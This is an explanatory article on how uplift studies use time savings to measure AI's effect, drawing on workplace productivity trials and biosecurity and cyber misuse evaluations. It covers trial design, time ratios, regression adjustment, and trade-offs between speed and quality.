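# Time savings as a measure of AI uplift, in workplace, cyber and biosecurity trials

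## What an uplift study is and what it records

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers give the same tasks to people with and without the system and compare the results. Employers and economists use these studies to find out whether AI makes workers more productive. Governments and AI developers use them to find out whether AI would help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous virus. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of the studies record how long people take, and a result such as "30% faster with AI" is easy to repeat and misread.

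### The basic terms

Uplift is the change in what people achieve that comes from giving them access to an AI system. If an insurer's clerks settle eight claims a day without a chatbot and ten with one, the uplift is two claims a day. If they settle seven with it, because they spend time correcting its letters, the uplift is minus one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer, since not every such study finds an improvement. When the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) described its early tests, it warned that language models are frequently wrong and may even leave a novice, a person with little or no training in the field, less capable than before.

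Randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI system makes the two groups differ, on average, only in their access to it. If people chose for themselves, the clerks who asked for a chatbot might already be the quickest in the office, and comparing them with everyone else would overstate the time it saves. The group with the system is called the AI arm of the trial, and the group without it is the control arm. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early example. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each set to a control arm with only the internet and half to an arm with the internet and GPT-4, a language model. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, all but one of them randomized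 trials with at least two arms. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

A participant assigned to the AI arm may never open the chatbot. Comparing people by assigned arm, whether or not they used the AI, measures the effect of *offering* access, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines, distinguishes this from the effect on people who use the system. An employer buying licences for a whole department wants to know the effect of the offer, since some staff will ignore it. A security agency may care more about the effect on users, because an attacker who sought AI help will presumably use it.

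An outcome measure is whatever a trial records for each participant or task. For the clerks, it might be minutes per claim. OpenAI recorded five: expert scores for accuracy, completeness and innovation, the time each task took, and participants' own ratings of its difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that used a physical test. To pass the cell-culture task, a participant had to carry a line of cells through three successive transfers with more than 85% of them alive.

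The insurer, though, wants claims settled correctly at lower cost. Minutes per claim is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure because it is easier to get than the one that matters. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to represent. A bathroom scale, for example, has high construct validity as a measure of weight but rather low construct validity as a measure of health. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes this from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. A trial can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, minutes per claim might fall by the same amount in every insurance office in the country and still be a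 poor guide to whether the claims were settled correctly.

Construct validity can fail when an outcome covers only the part of the work that AI makes easier, as when a trial times the drafting of a letter but not the checking. It can also fail when AI raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. This may have happened in an OpenAI study, where participants with GPT-4 submitted longer answers with more relevant detail. The company could not tell whether they had learned more or only written more down. An expert's quality score is therefore a proxy too, and time should get the same scrutiny as other imperfect measures.

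### Competing definitions of uplift

Organisations that run or commission these studies define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The AI Safety Institute's definition of February 2024 was far narrower, covering how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search. A later report from the institute, *Long-Form Tasks* by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, drops the reference to bad actors and describes an uplift study as one that assesses how much AI improves a user's performance on a task.

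Among developers, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or execute an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, over what public tools alone allow. They distinguish "generative" uplift, the gain when the model helps to write a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, the gain when it helps to improve an existing plan. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI used "uplift" as most people in the field do, for the advantage of participants with GPT-4 over participants with only the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is therefore too sweeping when it says that OpenAI rarely uses the word, and then for changes in performance between versions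 of a model.

A trial that finds clerks working 30% faster with AI has found uplift as RAND defines it, but not as the AI Safety Institute originally did. Readers will misunderstand a misuse report if they take "uplift" to mean any gain, or "no uplift" to mean that the AI was useless. The neutral sense covers every case because it counts a change of any size in either direction as uplift and treats the purpose of the task as a separate matter.

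Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give the narrower, harmful kind a formula. Their uplift ratio is

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone).

The uplift ratio U is the score with AI divided by the score without it. A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well. If a person scores zero alone and above zero with AI, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result, U = ∞, as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before. Finishing times have no equivalent, because a person who would never finish unaided has no unaided time to compare with the assisted one. Comparing times therefore makes sense only for people who could already do the task. How often that is true depends on the kind of trial.

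### Workplace trials and misuse trials

Uplift studies come in two broad traditions, which share a method and not much else.

| | Workplace trials | Misuse trials |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid professionals, or students standing in for them | Novices or people with modest skills, standing in for attackers; sometimes experts for comparison |
| Success without AI | Most people can finish | Most people fail when the result has to work in practice |
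| Control condition | The usual tools, minus the AI system under test | Internet search and other public sources, without AI |
| Unit of randomization | A person, a team or a single task | Usually a person, sometimes a team |
| Length | From under an hour to months | From a single session of a few hours to about two months |
| Typical outcome | Time per task, output per hour, quality | Success or failure, steps completed, expert scores; time as an extra |
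| Question | What does the work cost, and how much gets done? | Does serious harm become possible? |
| Decision | Whether to buy the system, and for which work | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards |

Failure rates in misuse trials can be very high. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, 9 of 153 participants across both arms completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested 157 people on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that users almost never succeeded in the harder challenges, even with AI tools. They also found that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models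 of 2025 did, so the high failure rates seen so far may not last.

In OpenAI's trial, 98 of the 100 participants finished in the time allowed, but they only had to submit written answers, which could be wrong, and did not have to make anything. In any trial that does not check the result before stopping the clock, finishing does not mean the participant succeeded.

Neither workplace researchers nor misuse researchers get quite the participants they want. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Misuse researchers have a harder problem because real attackers do not sign up for experiments. Each team also defines "novice" differently, so a gain for novices in one trial may not apply to novices in another. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed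 college-level course in a relevant science and excluded anyone with a degree in it. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. OpenAI's student group was more educated and experienced than the company had planned.

Uplift is measured relative to a control arm, so it also depends on the tools that arm uses. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what it adds to autocomplete. In misuse trials the comparison is usually with the internet, which keeps changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines increasingly contain AI and that control participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked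 language models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control arm still reported occasional use of AI tools. As control participants use more AI, measured uplift shrinks even if the system under test has got no worse.

A related difficulty arises when people work side by side. A clerk with the chatbot may share its template letters with a colleague who doesn't have it, which is a reason to randomize whole teams. Some trials with software developers instead randomize each task, so that everyone works both with AI and without it. In misuse research, Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND exercise that assigned 15 teams, rather than individuals, to plan biological attacks with or without a language model. Assigning teams limits how much a trial can show, because 15 teams give at most 15 independent results, however many people are in them.

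The main difference between the traditions is whose improvement counts. An employer can act on an average, because if the average clerk saves an hour a day, the department gains, and it hardly matters which clerk gained most. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that safety research looks at the worst case, which is the gain to a determined bad actor. One participant who becomes able to do something dangerous may matter more than modest improvements in a hundred others, and an average can hide that participant's gain.

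### Why trials record time

Time is easy to record. OpenAI took completion times directly from its participant data, but to score accuracy, completeness and innovation, it needed rubrics from specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. An expert with a doctorate in virology applied the rubrics, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an automatic grader checked them again.

It is also objective, at least in the sense that two people reading the same clock will agree. Graders often do not. When Pencharz and colleagues had experts re-mark a sample of laboratory plans written by language models, all of which an automatic grader had passed as feasible, the experts downgraded more than 70% of them. (Someone still has to decide when a task counts as done, and that can be as much a matter of judgement as any grade.)

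Researchers can also express a time saving as a percentage and compare it with savings on very different tasks, because time has a natural zero. Two hours is half of four hours, whereas an essay marked 8 out of 10 is not twice as good as one marked 4. Time converts into money more directly than any quality score does. If a translator paid $40 an hour finishes a three-hour job in two, the employer can record a saving of $40.

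These advantages made time the headline figure early on. The best-known workplace trials of 2023 gave people ChatGPT for short writing tasks, or Copilot for a small programming exercise, and prominently reported how much faster they finished. Those trials tested systems that are now several generations old on brief, self-contained tasks, so their percentages should not be read as estimates of how much time AI saves in a working week today.

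Misuse researchers still measured time but relied on it less. It was one of OpenAI's five outcomes. Hong and colleagues, whose participants often had several laboratory tasks running at once, treated time to completion as a proxy for the efficiency of the whole workflow, not as a direct measure of speed on any one task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists speed as a tempting measure that can improve without any gain in human skill, and warns that AI tools can change the nature of the task itself. With the chatbot, for example, the clerk spends the time reading a letter and deciding whether to trust it instead of composing one, so the times with and without the chatbot measure different activities.

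In early work ahead of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the AI Safety Institute compared language models with web search. In many instances both gave users broadly the same level of information, but the models were sometimes faster, so users could save time without learning more. In other instances the models could coach users and help them troubleshoot, which may have let them do something they could not have done with a search engine. A study could record a time saving in either case, so a saving alone does not show that a person can do more, or do it better.

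## How a time saving is calculated and what it assumes

To calculate a figure such as "20% less time with AI", researchers decide when the clock starts and stops, compare the arms with and without AI, adjust for differences in task difficulty and put an interval around the result. Each of these choices can change the figure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes these choices in unusual detail. The study, run at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 real tasks from their own projects. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The tools date from early 2025, so the results illustrate the method better than they reflect programming today.

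### From time records to a ratio

Each developer reported how many hours of active work a task took before the code was ready to merge into the project. This included time spent fixing problems a reviewer had found, but not time spent waiting for a review.

When the study ended, 27 tasks had not yet been reviewed. For these, the researchers used the average post-review time in the same arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. This choice had little effect on the main result, which was that tasks took 19% longer with AI. When the researchers instead assumed a full hour for one arm and no time for the other, the figure changed to 14% or 23%, depending on which arm was given the hour.

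The basic comparison is the time ratio, which is the time taken with AI divided by the time taken without it:

R = (mean time with AI) ÷ (mean time without AI).

The share of time saved is 1 − R. The gain in output per hour is 1/R − 1, which is a different percentage.

| Time ratio | Change in time | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% less | 100% more |
| 0.8 | 20% less | 25% more |
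| 1 | none | none |
| 1.19 | 19% more | 16% less |

"Faster" can refer to a percentage cut in time or a percentage increase in speed, and the gap between the two figures widens as the saving grows. In the best-known Copilot experiment, programmers took 56% less time with the tool, which means they worked more than twice as fast. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a percentage cut in time and concede that this is a mild abuse of language, since speed is a rate.

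### Adjusting for difficulty

In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the developers had forecast, before the coin flip, how long each task would take without AI, and the average forecast was 116 minutes for the tasks that ended up in the AI arm and 106 for the others. By chance, the AI arm had slightly harder work. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a method that fits an equation to the records:

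ln T = α + β × AI + δ × ln F + ε

T is the time a task took, and ln is the natural logarithm. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the forecast, and ε is the unexplained variation. α sets the general level, and δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts. The number of interest is β, the difference AI makes to ln T between tasks with the same forecast. For such tasks, e^β is the ratio of the time taken with AI to the time taken without it. Here β was about 0.172, which gives a ratio of about 1.19.

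Logarithms suit task times because AI is more likely to change them by a proportion than by a fixed number of minutes. On a log scale, a fall from 10 minutes to 8 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 80. Logarithms also reduce the influence of very long tasks, which can dominate a plain average even though there are only a few of them and many short ones.

The forecast has to be made before random assignment. A developer who already knows that AI is available might give a lower forecast, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this a general rule, and recommends also collecting people's earlier performance and their experience with AI before assignment. Forecasts need not be accurate, as long as they separate long tasks from short ones. In this study the correlation between forecast and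 actual times was about 0.6. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) applied the same regression to a later METR experiment and found a 6% saving across the whole sample.

The interval is also calculated on the log scale. The standard error of β, a measure of its uncertainty, was 0.080. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of β runs from about 0.016 to 0.329, which converts to between 2% and 39% more time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced this interval from METR's public data, then tried a method designed for small numbers of people, because only 16 developers did the 246 tasks and so the results are not all independent. The second interval ran from 0.2% less time to 42% more, so it just includes no effect. Lijo also calculated that a study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting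 a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks.

### Averages that disagree

Suppose AI cuts one task from 10 minutes to 5 and lengthens another from 100 minutes to 110. The two time ratios are 0.5 and 1.1. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.74, which is a 26% saving. Their ordinary mean is 0.8, a 20% saving. But the total time rises by 4.5%, from 110 minutes to 115.

All three figures are correct. A regression on log time gives the geometric figure, which counts the short task as much as the long one. An employer who pays by the hour needs to know the total time, so Lijo recommends the ratio of mean times. The figures can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a tool slows people down on typical tasks but saves time on the long ones that fill most of the week.

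Lijo's re-analysis of the METR data shows how much the choice matters in practice. The figures are the extra time taken with AI:

| | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of mean times | 24% | 34% |

Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between 34% and 19% to the harder tasks in the AI arm. That explains only part of it, since the mean times still differ by 24% after the same adjustment. The rest comes from a difference in spread between the arms. As Becker and colleagues note, β can be converted directly into a ratio of mean times only if the unexplained variation is the same in both arms. Lijo found that it was a little larger with AI (a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale, against 0.60). If the logs of the times follow a bell curve, this difference multiplies the ratio by e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or about 1.04, which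 raises 19% to roughly 23%.

The two-task example gives the time for each task both with and without AI. Most trials don't have both times, because a developer, for instance, fixes a given bug only once. Researchers can still estimate the geometric mean ratio and the ratio of mean times, because both need only an average from each arm. They cannot calculate the saving on any single task or count the tasks on which AI helped. Lijo found that the share of tasks on which AI helped in the METR data could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

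### Which clock

When an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, does part of the work, time can be measured in several ways. Suppose a programmer starts two agents on two tasks at the same time, spends 15 minutes instructing and checking each one, and has both results an hour after starting. Calendar time, from start to finish, is one hour. Active working time is 30 minutes. The time with AI work in progress, added up over the two tasks, is two hours. If the programmer would have needed three hours to do both tasks by hand, the time ratio is 0.33 using calendar time, 0.17 using active working time, and 0.67 using the time with AI work in progress.

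Calendar time matters when there is a deadline, and active time matters when someone is paying wages. The laboratory times that Hong and colleagues recorded were closer to calendar time. METR (2026) measured active time for seven of its staff from their sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. It counted each ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted that window only once even if several agents were running.

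Speedup ratios are largest when they count only the model's running time. OpenAI announced that models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that an expert took 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 took about 4.5, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to review the draft. Including that review limits the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every draft is perfect.

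Self-reported time can be a record of hours worked or an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. People seem to record their hours fairly well. On the tasks for which Becker and colleagues had screen recordings, AI slowed developers by 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own records. But when the same developers estimated AI's effect afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

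### Five conditions

A time saving equals a gain in output or capability only when all of the following hold.

1. Everyone finishes. If two people out of ten finish without AI, in two hours each, and six out of ten finish with it, in an average of three, then AI seems to have made people 50% slower when it has tripled the number who succeed.
2. The finished work is equally good. Some developers in the later experiment told METR that the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI.
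3. The tasks compared are the same. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand, but that the project hardly needed.
4. The clock records the work. A clerk drafts a letter in five minutes instead of fifteen, and a supervisor spends ten unrecorded minutes correcting it.
5. The timed step limits the final result. A chatbot halves the time it takes to plan a cell-culture experiment, but the cells grow no faster.

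If all five assumptions hold, a time ratio of 0.8 means that people can produce a quarter more work of the same standard in the same hours. To help protect against violations of these assumptions, Becker and colleagues had developers list their tasks before learning which ones allowed AI, and most of the code went through the project's usual review. When many participants fail, as in cyber trials, researchers can use restricted mean time, which counts anyone who has not succeeded by the deadline as having taken the full time allowed.

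Differences in quality are harder to remove. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), on one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, sets out a way to compare times at equal accuracy. The researchers fit a line to the control arm's results to estimate how time rises with accuracy. They use it to predict how long the control arm would need to match the AI arm's accuracy, then subtract the AI arm's actual time. Suppose clerks without AI average 30 minutes and 70% accuracy, and each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy goes with 5 more minutes. If clerks with AI average 25 minutes and 80%, those without it would need 35 minutes to match them, so the adjusted saving is 10 minutes rather than 5. The line is the method's weak point, because the clerks were not randomly assigned to spend more or less time. If the most accurate clerks are also the quickest,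 the line slopes downwards and the method predicts that the control arm could do better work in less time.

Keeping the tasks the same is hard because people change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But in eight hours the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. METR shows that the gain in the value of the work lies between the two if people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps. The two gains can be far apart. If AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, they are 67% and 200%, and the gain in value in METR's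 example is 124%.

Many estimates based on records of AI use can overstate the time saved, because they start from the work people did with AI and count how long the same work would have taken without it. Epoch AI, a research group, treats its own estimate for software engineers as an upper bound, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast, but the median answers for how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both are self-reports, and METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high.

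The mix of tasks also affects how much a saving on one step speeds up the whole job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In its study of Claude Code sessions, METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would previously have taken 20 hours, so the gain is 2.5 times. If the even split instead describes a day before AI, the same work now takes five hours rather than eight, and the gain is only 1.6 times.

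## Quality and errors in workplace trials

AI can change both how fast people work and how well, but a gain in one does not always bring a gain in the other. One reason is that people choose how to use the time they save. A clerk who could finish a letter ten minutes early may keep improving it, start the next one or take a break. If the clerk keeps improving it, a trial that records only minutes per letter will show no saving. The other reason is that AI can produce work that looks finished but is wrong. If a letter quotes the wrong clause of a policy, the clerk saves time by sending it, but someone else loses time when the customer complains.

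### Better work or quicker work

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, asked 453 professionals with university degrees to write two short pieces typical of their jobs, such as press releases or delicate emails. After the first piece, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The control arm took 27 minutes on average to write the second piece, and the AI arm was 11 minutes (40%) faster. Experienced people in the same occupations, who did not know which writers had ChatGPT, graded the AI arm's work 18% higher. About 80% of the AI arm used ChatGPT, but so did 10–20% of the control arm, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these differences between the arms.

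People with low grades on the first piece of writing got better grades on the second and saved about 10 minutes. Those with high grades kept them and saved about as much time.

Few people used the time to improve what ChatGPT had written. A third reported submitting its first answer unedited. Just over half said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and those who edited for longer did not tend to get better grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT text at least as highly as the participants' versions.

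A trial can fix how long participants spend on a task, so that any benefit from AI appears in the quality of their work rather than as time saved. Noy and Zhang required a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each piece. With ChatGPT, this group's grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the rest of the trial, but the rise in this smaller group was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

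The trial could not show whether the text was true. Its tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and Noy and Zhang judged that checking every claim in an open-ended research task would exceed their budget for graders. They expected that having to check facts would reduce the time saved in real jobs.

People sometimes take longer with AI but do better work, so their results would look like a failure if judged on time alone. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which physicians with AI spent about two more minutes on each case and scored higher for their reasoning.

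### Points per minute

Quality and time can be combined into a single measure, such as points scored per minute. *AI and the future of work*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), describes a trial with 500 people recruited through Prolific. The institute randomly assigned four general office tasks among them and randomly gave some of them a language model from early 2025. The AI group scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute, but the institute found no statistically significant difference in time.

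These figures look inconsistent. If time had not changed at all, 25% more points would mean 25% more points per minute. But a difference that is not statistically significant need not be zero. The institute estimated all three effects on a log scale, and on that scale

ratio of points per minute = ratio of points ÷ time ratio

1.61 = 1.25 ÷ R, so R ≈ 0.78.

The three figures are consistent if the AI arm took about 22% less time, but times varied so much between people that chance could explain a gap that large.

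Results varied so much between the four tasks that the 61% average describes none of them well. AI cut the time spent interpreting information for other people by 42% and raised points per minute on that task by 102%, with no significant change in quality. It raised scores by 22% on monitoring a process and by 23% on drafting a technical specification, with no significant effect on time for either. It made no significant difference on any measure for planning and prioritising work.

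Measuring points per minute also means assuming, as the AI Security Institute states, that every extra minute adds the same amount of quality, so 10 points in 5 minutes is as good as 20 points in 10. People can therefore rate higher by stopping early. Someone who scores 6 points in 2 minutes rates higher than someone who scores 20 in 10, even if no employer could use a 6-point report.

### Shorter chats and solved problems

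Customer support is well suited to studying speed and quality together, because companies already record how long each conversation takes and whether it solved the problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents for a business software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an older model, suggested replies during online chats, which agents could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The main study, which was not randomized, compared agents who had just gained access with agents who had not.

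Access to AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter. Agents handled about 15% more chats per hour because chats were shorter and they could manage more of them at once. Timing single chats would therefore have understated the gain. The share of chats that solved the customer's problem rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

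These averages include a loss of quality among the most skilled fifth of agents, whose resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. These agents also solved no more problems per hour than before, while the least skilled fifth solved 36% more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may distract top agents, or tempt them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Top agents nevertheless followed more of the suggestions over time.

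*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar idea at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Agents with access finished chats sooner and received better customer satisfaction ratings, which are a proxy for good service. But there was no detectable change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

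At Alibaba, too, the top agents did worse with the AI assistant. Ratings fell for the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, and more of their customers came back for help. Ni and colleagues found that when these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and answered more slowly later in the conversation, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that already worked. Relying too much on AI is an unlikely cause, because they used the assistant less than their colleagues did and trusted it less.

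### Convincing wrong answers

Quality fell much more when researchers chose a task that the AI got wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., *Organization Science*, March 2026) reports a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by working through 18 questions on design, market analysis and publicity, which GPT-4 handled well. Consultants with AI reached the last question about 25% sooner than the control arm, which took 84 minutes. They answered 91–93% of the questions, against 82% without AI, and their answers earned grades about 32% higher. Nobody could leave early, and the last question, an outline of a long article, was meant to fill any remaining time, so the 25% reflects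 faster work on the earlier questions rather than a shorter session.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interviews changed the answer. Given the instructions and files, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers had tested tasks to find one that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would not.

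| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Correct recommendations per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The last two rows are calculated from the average times and the shares correct. Consultants made almost the same number of correct recommendations per hour with AI as without it, but two to four times as many wrong ones. Those who also got the introduction to prompts were the fastest and the most often wrong, although there is only weak evidence that the introduction made them less accurate than consultants with GPT-4 alone.

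The wrong answers were also hard to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each argument for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. Wrong recommendations written with AI averaged about 7, compared with about 6 for right ones written without AI, so a manager who skimmed the reports for good reasoning would often have preferred the wrong ones.

Whether AI was worth using on this task depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation does. Lijo calculates a break-even point by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the error rate. Consultants who had GPT-4 and the introduction saved 11.5 minutes per task and made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so the break-even point is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes per error. For GPT-4 alone it is 49 minutes. AI therefore saved time overall only if someone could discover and undo a wrong recommendation in under about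 48 minutes. The whole task took 38 minutes without AI, and a company that invests in the wrong brand is likely to lose much more than that.

This task shows that skilled people working in their own field can miss an AI's mistake and finish sooner because they missed it. It cannot show how often AI misleads consultants, since it is a single task, picked because a model from April 2023 failed at it. Newer models may well solve it.

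### Catches and misses

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install harmful software). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested the agent with 167 security analysts. Its main outcome was true positives per analyst minute, the number of phishing emails analysts correctly identified divided by the minutes they spent. This rate was up to 6.5 times as high with the agent as without it.

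Bono attributes 83% of the gain to analysts not having to read harmless emails, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent closes every email it classes as harmless and passes only the rest to analysts. The agent had made no mistakes on this collection of 93 emails, so every email an analyst opened would be phishing, compared with about 12% of the full collection. Analysts who saw the verdicts worked through a full queue of 25 emails in 11% less time than the control arm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

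True positives per minute does not count the phishing emails that analysts miss. To test the effect of the agent's errors, Bono attached false verdicts to some emails. Analysts who saw a phishing email labelled harmless missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control arm. They were more careful when the agent raised an alarm. They spent 53% more time on phishing emails than the control arm did, and when the alarm was false, they were misled barely more often than analysts who judged the same emails alone.

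With the faultless agent, analysts would work faster and catch 88% of phishing emails, against 79% without it. If the agent finds only 80% of phishing emails, analysts still identify five times as many per minute, but the share they catch falls to 70%. The trial was too small to establish whether that fall is real. But a single missed email can let an attacker into a company's network, so a security team needs to know the share caught as well as the rate per minute.

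### Review, rejection and hidden errors

An employer can estimate in advance whether AI will save time if someone reviews its work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, the paper behind OpenAI's test of that name, calculate how long a task takes if an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

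M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, w is the chance that the expert accepts the draft, and H is the time by hand. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes by hand, the AI attempt and review together take 10 minutes, and the expert accepts half the drafts. The expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, which saves 20 minutes. If the expert accepts fewer than one draft in six, using the AI takes longer on average than writing the report by hand, because the attempt and review take a sixth of the time by hand.

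In GDPval, reviewing a draft took more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand, so experts had to accept more than about 28% of drafts to save time. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of drafts that graders preferred to a human expert's work as the acceptance rate. For GPT-5 this was 39%, which makes experts 1.12 times as fast as they are alone if they try one draft, and 1.39 times as fast if they keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. For the older GPT-4o the rate was 12.5%, and trying one draft slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed.

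That acceptance rate uses a strict standard, since a draft can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts examined the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was acceptable but weaker. If reviewers redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, they would work a little over twice as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

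The formula assumes that review catches every serious error. Suppose that in the 60-minute example, 10% of the AI drafts the expert accepted contain a serious error that review missed and that takes 300 minutes to deal with later. Accepted AI drafts make up half of all reports, so these errors add an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 300 = 15 minutes per report. The expected time rises from 40 to 55 minutes, which reduces the saving from 20 minutes to 5.

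| Accepted drafts with a hidden error | Expected time | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 minutes | 20 minutes saved |
| 10% | 55 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
| 13.3% | 60 minutes | No difference |
| 20% | 70 minutes | 10 minutes lost |

In general, if a share e of accepted drafts hide an error and each error costs C minutes, AI saves time only when

w × (H − e × C) > M + R.

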